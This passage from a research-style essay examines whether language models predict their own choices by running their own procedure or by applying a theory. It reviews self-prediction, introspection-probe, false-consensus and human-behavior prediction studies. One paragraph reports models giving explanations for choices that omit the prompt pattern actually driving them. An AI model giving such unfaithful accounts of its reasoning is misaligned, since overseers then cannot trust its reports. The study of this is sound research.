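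The hardest problem for Binder's positive result is that a similar model might predict the target as well as the target predicts itself. In Li's experiment, an earlier Llama model matched the target at explaining the target's own features. None of the later studies' main results comes from repeating Binder's task with such a closely related model. If Llama 3 trained on Llama 3.1's replies and then predicted them as well as Llama 3.1 did, we could no longer call the self-prediction advantage privileged access. It could still involve simulation, because on Stich and Nichols's account the predictor's decision-making only has to be similar to the target's.

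## When a model predicts a choice, does it run its own procedure or apply a theory?

To determine how a model reaches a prediction, we need to know what running its own procedure would involve and when the results would differ from those of applying a theory, because comparing accuracy isn't enough.

### Two steps before the first token

Binder and colleagues propose a mechanism they call *self-simulation*. Suppose a user quotes the words "Near the summits of Mount" and asks for the second character of the model's continuation. The model has to answer in one *forward pass*, a single run through the network's layers that produces probabilities for the next token. According to the hypothesis, earlier layers compute what the model would have written after the quoted words, say "Fuji". Later layers then extract the second character, and the model outputs "u" without ever writing "Fuji".

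This is reuse in Hurley's sense only if the first step runs on the same machinery that would have produced "Fuji" if the user had just asked for a continuation. Binder and colleagues present the mechanism as speculation, since they measured behavior and didn't look inside the models.

Other research makes the first step plausible by showing that a model can work out a word well before writing it. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku writing rhyming couplets. By the end of the first line, the model's activity represented candidate rhymes for the end of the second. When the researchers suppressed the planned word or injected another, the second line changed. The second step requires the model to build on a result it hasn't written down. Language models have difficulty doing this, and GPT-3.5 may not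 have been able to.

Researchers could test the hypothesis directly on an open model by looking for the activity that represents "Fuji" in the middle layers, replacing it with the activity for "Rainier", and checking whether the answer changes from "u" to "a". If the same replacement changed the model's ordinary continuation too, the model would be using the same intermediate result for both tasks. Binder and colleagues leave this kind of work to future research.

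### Where the two accounts disagree

Self-simulation should fail when the answer depends on more text than the model can work out in one pass, whereas a theory has no such limit. The models' failures on long replies therefore fit self-simulation, and suggest that the models had no good theory of themselves to use instead.

Models could learn a theory for some questions. To predict whether it will abandon an answer when a user asks "Are you sure?", a model would have to simulate both its answer and its reaction to the challenge. After training on such questions, Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 74.5% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing the more common outcome. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behavior, predicted Llama correctly 76.5% of the time. Both models had probably learned a general rule about when Llama abandons an answer, and Llama had no advantage in predicting itself.

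Calibration is better evidence for self-simulation. A simulating model could consider several candidate replies at once and weight its predictions for the second letter by the probability of each reply. Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict only their most likely answer were also calibrated for their second and third most likely answers. A predictor using a theory can also spread its predictions over several answers, but the spread then reflects what the predictor doesn't know. An outsider who can't tell whether Llama will answer "cat" or "bear" will divide its prediction between "a" and "e", even if Llama answers "cat" every time.

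Predictions made by simulation should also change whenever the model's behavior does, while predictions from a theory should stay the same until the model updates the theory. GPT-4o's predictions mostly changed with its behavior and Llama's often didn't, but the fine-tuning that changed the models' behavior may also have changed their beliefs about themselves.

If a model predicts its own behavior from a theory of how AI assistants behave, its predictions should be as accurate when it is asked about AI systems in general as when it is asked about itself, and a capable outsider with the same evidence should do at least as well. *Strangers to Themselves* reports both results. Claude Opus 4.8 also did at least as well as Qwen and Llama at predicting how edits to a prompt would affect those two models.

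Models' explanations of their own choices also look theory-driven. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which the examples in a prompt always listed the correct answer first. Models then favored the first option, but they generally gave other reasons for their choices and didn't mention the pattern. The shoppers who chose among garments made the same mistake.

The evidence for simulation thus comes from short replies, and the evidence for theory comes from longer or more general behavior. Some psychologists think people similarly use simulation for quick judgments and theory for slower ones.

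### Private information without simulation

A model could also predict itself from a theory that nobody else has. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, discuss an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues that may be an example. Plunkett's group fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini to choose on behalf of 100 invented agents, each choosing between two options of a particular kind, such as condos or refrigerators. Every option had five numerical attributes. For each agent, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100 for how much each attribute mattered, then trained the models on the resulting choices without showing them the weights.

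The models' reports of how heavily they had weighted each attribute correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights driving their choices. The original models' guesses about those weights were close to uncorrelated (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about what people want in a condo wasn't enough to infer them. After further training on accurate reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 for kinds of choice that this training hadn't covered.

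The models had learned something about their own choices that no text had stated. But as Plunkett's group acknowledges, the fine-tuning might have stored a description of the preferences along with the preferences. A model that looked up this description would be predicting from a theory, although a private and fairly accurate one. Simulation is less likely here, because one imagined choice between two condos reveals little about five separate weights. The model would have to simulate many choices and compare them before answering.

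Privileged access alone is therefore weak evidence of simulation. But a stored self-description explains Binder's results poorly, because it would have to include facts as specific as the second letter of the animal Llama names after "fish, dog, panda".

### Predicting the outcome of reasoning

*Me, Myself, and π* tests whether a model can predict a choice it makes only after long reasoning. The researchers generated ethical dilemmas with two options and kept 196 on which three AI judges disagreed. A model reasoned through each dilemma ten times, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it gave to the two options. In separate prompts, without reasoning, the model gave an immediate verdict and predicted what it would conclude if it did reason. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned conclusions than its immediate verdicts were.

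Self-simulation can't easily explain this success, because the model can't work through a page of argument in one forward pass. GPT-5.2 may instead have learned how reasoning usually shifts its verdicts, for example towards more even probabilities. If so, it combined an immediate verdict with a theory of how reasoning would change it. The prompt encouraged this approach by telling the model to concentrate on its own biases and tendencies.

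The same paper looks for a mechanism in an open model, Qwen3-32B. In a sample dilemma, the researchers estimated which option the model was leaning towards at each layer. The immediate verdict and the prediction diverged at layer 60. The network draws on information from earlier tokens through a process called *attention*. Across the dilemmas, the last token's attention at that layer was more widely spread during prediction than during the immediate verdict. In the sample dilemma, the token's attention to itself was 0.008 during prediction and 0.059 during the immediate verdict.

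To test whether the difference mattered, the researchers copied the attention pattern from the prediction into the run that produced the immediate verdict. The copied pattern accounted for 23.9% of the shift between the two answers. They call the effect *attention diffusion* and conjecture that it makes the model consider the dilemma more broadly, as written reasoning would.

The intervention shows that attention contributes to the difference between predicting and deciding. It doesn't show that Qwen first computes an answer and then extracts a property of that answer, which is what self-simulation requires. It also leaves about three quarters of the shift unexplained. Attention might have spread out simply because the prediction prompt contained more instructions. A better control would use nearly the same words to ask what another model would conclude after reasoning.

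*Me, Myself, and π* also reports that, across its four tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), without special training. Most later studies found less favorable results. But none of the models was a near-copy of another, so similarity could still explain the advantage.

### Computing an answer and representing oneself

Even if a model predicts its choices by running its own decision procedure, it could do so without representing itself. Singh and colleagues distinguish first-order computation, which represents the task (such as which mountain fits the sentence), from second-order computation, which represents the model's own processing (such as "my answer was a guess"). They compare this to the difference between an ordinary computer program, which uses the values in its memory, and a *reflective* program, which can also get descriptions of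 those values and act on them.

In the Mount Fuji example, both steps can be first-order. The model computes "Fuji" and then a fact about that word, without having to represent "Fuji" as its own answer. Singh and colleagues therefore grant that self-simulation would give a model privileged access, but they deny that it would be introspection in the strong sense, which requires second-order computation.

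This is a problem for Goldman's version of simulation theory, in which the simulator has to identify the state she produces, but not for Gordon's. The argument is about whether she can recognize that state, not whether she uses her own procedure to produce it.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether two earlier experiments had shown privileged access. In the first, researchers divided a model's internal activity into two categories and showed the model example sentences labeled by category. The model could then label new sentences, which seemed to require access to its own activity. Singh and colleagues trained a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier, on the network's representation of the input words before any layer had processed them. The probe did as well as the model or better. When they defined the categories with randomly shuffled labels, so that the categories no longer matched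 the sentences' meaning, the model did only slightly better than it would have by always giving the more common label.

In the second experiment, models had to report, on a three-level scale, how strongly they held a known fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when a prompt claimed the capital was Rome. Llama 3 70B identified the correct level for the original fact 46% of the time, while a probe that received only the words "France" and "Rome" was right 50% of the time. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 48% and 57%. Familiar and unfamiliar names may simply tend to produce different levels.

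Neither experiment tested self-prediction, so the probes don't refute Binder's result. Binder had also already used an outside predictor much more powerful than a linear probe as the comparison.

Singh and colleagues had a different objection to the concept-injection experiments. They added trials in which they left the model's activity alone but filled the prompt with instructions to obsess over a concept. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection on 10.9% of trials with a real injection, 48.5% of trials with an obsessive prompt, and none of the trials with neither. With one version of a prompt that let Llama 3.1 70B choose between the two explanations, it correctly identified real injections 40.2% of the time but attributed them to the text 37.6% of the time. This supports the suspicion that the models only detect that something is unusual.

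To show that a model has second-order representations, Singh and colleagues would want evidence that the model uses them, for example to express more doubt or change its approach. They would also want tests that separate the state from the cue that usually accompanies it. They offer no single decisive test, because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

### Erring towards one's own choices

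A model that predicts others by running its own procedure should err towards its own choices when it fails to adjust for how the others differ. Binder's cross-trained models did this. A mistaken theory is unlikely to explain these errors, because the predictions were about things like the letters in animal names.

The evidence is thinner for predictions about people. The *false consensus effect* is people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their choices. Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, looked for it in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, LLaMA 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, using four stories from a 1977 study by Lee Ross and colleagues. In one, a driver has to decide whether to pay a speeding fine or contest it because the ticket contains an error.

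Choi and colleagues had the models play 40 university students, told each student which option they had chosen, and asked what percentage of people would agree. The size of the effect is how much more popular the first option seemed to students assigned it than to the other students. In the 1977 study, the effect in people was 17 to 22 percentage points. The models' effects ranged from 0 to 40.5 points and were usually smaller than people's, but every model showed a statistically significant effect in at least three of the four stories.

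A difference of this kind needn't be an error. Suppose a predictor considers every proportion of people who would sign a form equally likely, and her only evidence is her own choice. If she signs, the probability that the next person will sign is (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two thirds, and if she refuses, it is one third. A sensible predictor would therefore show a difference of 33 percentage points.

The students' choices also came from the prompt, so a model could treat them as evidence about people without making any choice itself. Other text in the prompt had large effects too. In a story set in a supermarket, adding arguments against the student's choice moved Claude 3's difference from +25.5 to −29.5 points and Mixtral's from +40.5 to −33.0. Choi and colleagues think the models probably learned the effect from human writing, in which case the models would be applying a theory.

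They assigned the choices because the models chose so consistently when free to. GPT-4, for example, made the same choice for all 40 students in three of the stories. These free choices allow a rough test of whether models project their own preferences. The first number in each cell below is the number of students, out of 40, for whom the model chose the first option. The second is the model's estimate of the percentage of people who would choose that option, averaged over the two assigned choices so that the effect of the assignment mostly cancels out.

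| First option | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | LLaMA 2 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a term paper alone | 40; 60% | 40; 50% | 40; 55% | 37; 60% |
| Sign, in the supermarket story | 40; 56% | 0; 48% | 40; 70% | 0; 56% |
| Pay the fine | 0; 61% | 20; 70% | 0; 70% | 0; 61% |
| Vote for a space program | 9; 50% | 40; 55% | 31; 52% | 0; 41% |

In the space story, models that voted for the program more often also expected more people to support it. The same tendency was weaker in the supermarket story. But three models contested the fine for every student and still expected most people to pay it. If they had simulated without adjustment, they would have predicted that most people would contest it. A theory that people generally obey the law would explain their prediction. Choi and colleagues suspect that safety training made the models reluctant to say that others would contest a fine.

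Results from four models from early 2024 can't establish much, and the orderly result in the space story could be chance. A more informative test would be to train a model to make some arbitrary choice, without telling it anything about people, and see whether its predictions about strangers moved in the same direction. If they did, the researchers would still need to check whether the training had also changed the model's general beliefs about what people prefer.

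### Base models as predictors of people

If post-training gives a model a default policy, and the model uses that policy to predict people, then post-training should make the model worse at predicting people who don't choose like an assistant. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. These include bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated dilemmas such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. In such games, people reward cooperation, retaliate, and protect their reputations.

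The study measured how well each model's predictions correlated with what people did. The base model beat its post-trained version in 213 comparisons, 9.7 times as many as it lost. In the paper's interpretation, post-training shifts predictions away from what people do and towards what they ought to do.

Base models have no choices of their own to project onto people, so their success shows that a model can predict people well without a default policy. Stich and Nichols define "theory" broadly enough to include what base models learned from human writing, and in these games that theory predicted people's choices better than a default policy did.

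The post-trained models' errors are harder to interpret. The models could be projecting the assistant's own choices onto people, or post-training could have made their theory of people too flattering, so that they expect people to be more cooperative or sensible than they are. Both explanations predict errors in the same direction whenever the assistant itself behaves well. To separate them, researchers could have each model play the games and look for rounds in which its own move differs from the one it would recommend. In those rounds, its predictions should err towards the move it makes if it is projecting, and towards the move it recommends if its theory is too flattering.

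The comparison has other limitations. Base models continued plain text while the post-trained models answered in chat format, which may account for some of the difference. Post-training could also have made the models worse at predicting human text in general, without giving them a decision procedure of their own to project.

### Does simulation require a body?

van Duijn and colleagues doubt that simulation theory applies to language models at all. In their view, simulation presupposes a body and a mental and emotional life of one's own, and it is hard to imagine what it would be in a system without these. A theory is much easier to account for, since human writing is full of beliefs and desires. "Little Red Riding Hood", for example, depends on the girl's not knowing that the wolf has taken her grandmother's place. They suggest that such stories act as training sets for reasoning about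 other minds.

They do see a partial parallel in role play, because a model writing as a character produces what someone in that position would be likely to say. But prediction training directly teaches a model to produce a character's words, so role play alone doesn't show that the model is reusing a procedure for making its own choices.

Some experiments support the idea that models track other people's beliefs. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a study of two models, each with about 7 billion weights, in which researchers could separately decode what a character believed and what was true. Steering the activity that represented these beliefs changed the models' answers. Simulation and a theory that refers to beliefs both require this separation, so the finding is compatible with either account.

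Some of the models' errors look more like misapplied theory than simulation. When researchers alter the story of Maxi and the chocolate so that Maxi knows where the chocolate is, models sometimes still answer as if he had a false belief. Someone who imagined being in Maxi's position would be unlikely to make that mistake, but a predictor that had learned how such stories usually go might well make it.

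The objection about bodies is strongest for choices that depend on hunger, fear or fatigue. A model has no appetite, so to predict what a hungry person will order, it has to use what it has learned about hungry people. The objection is weaker for choices that follow from reasoning, such as choosing the cheaper of two loans, because the model can do that reasoning itself. The objection doesn't apply when a model predicts its own reply, because the system that produces the reply has no body either.
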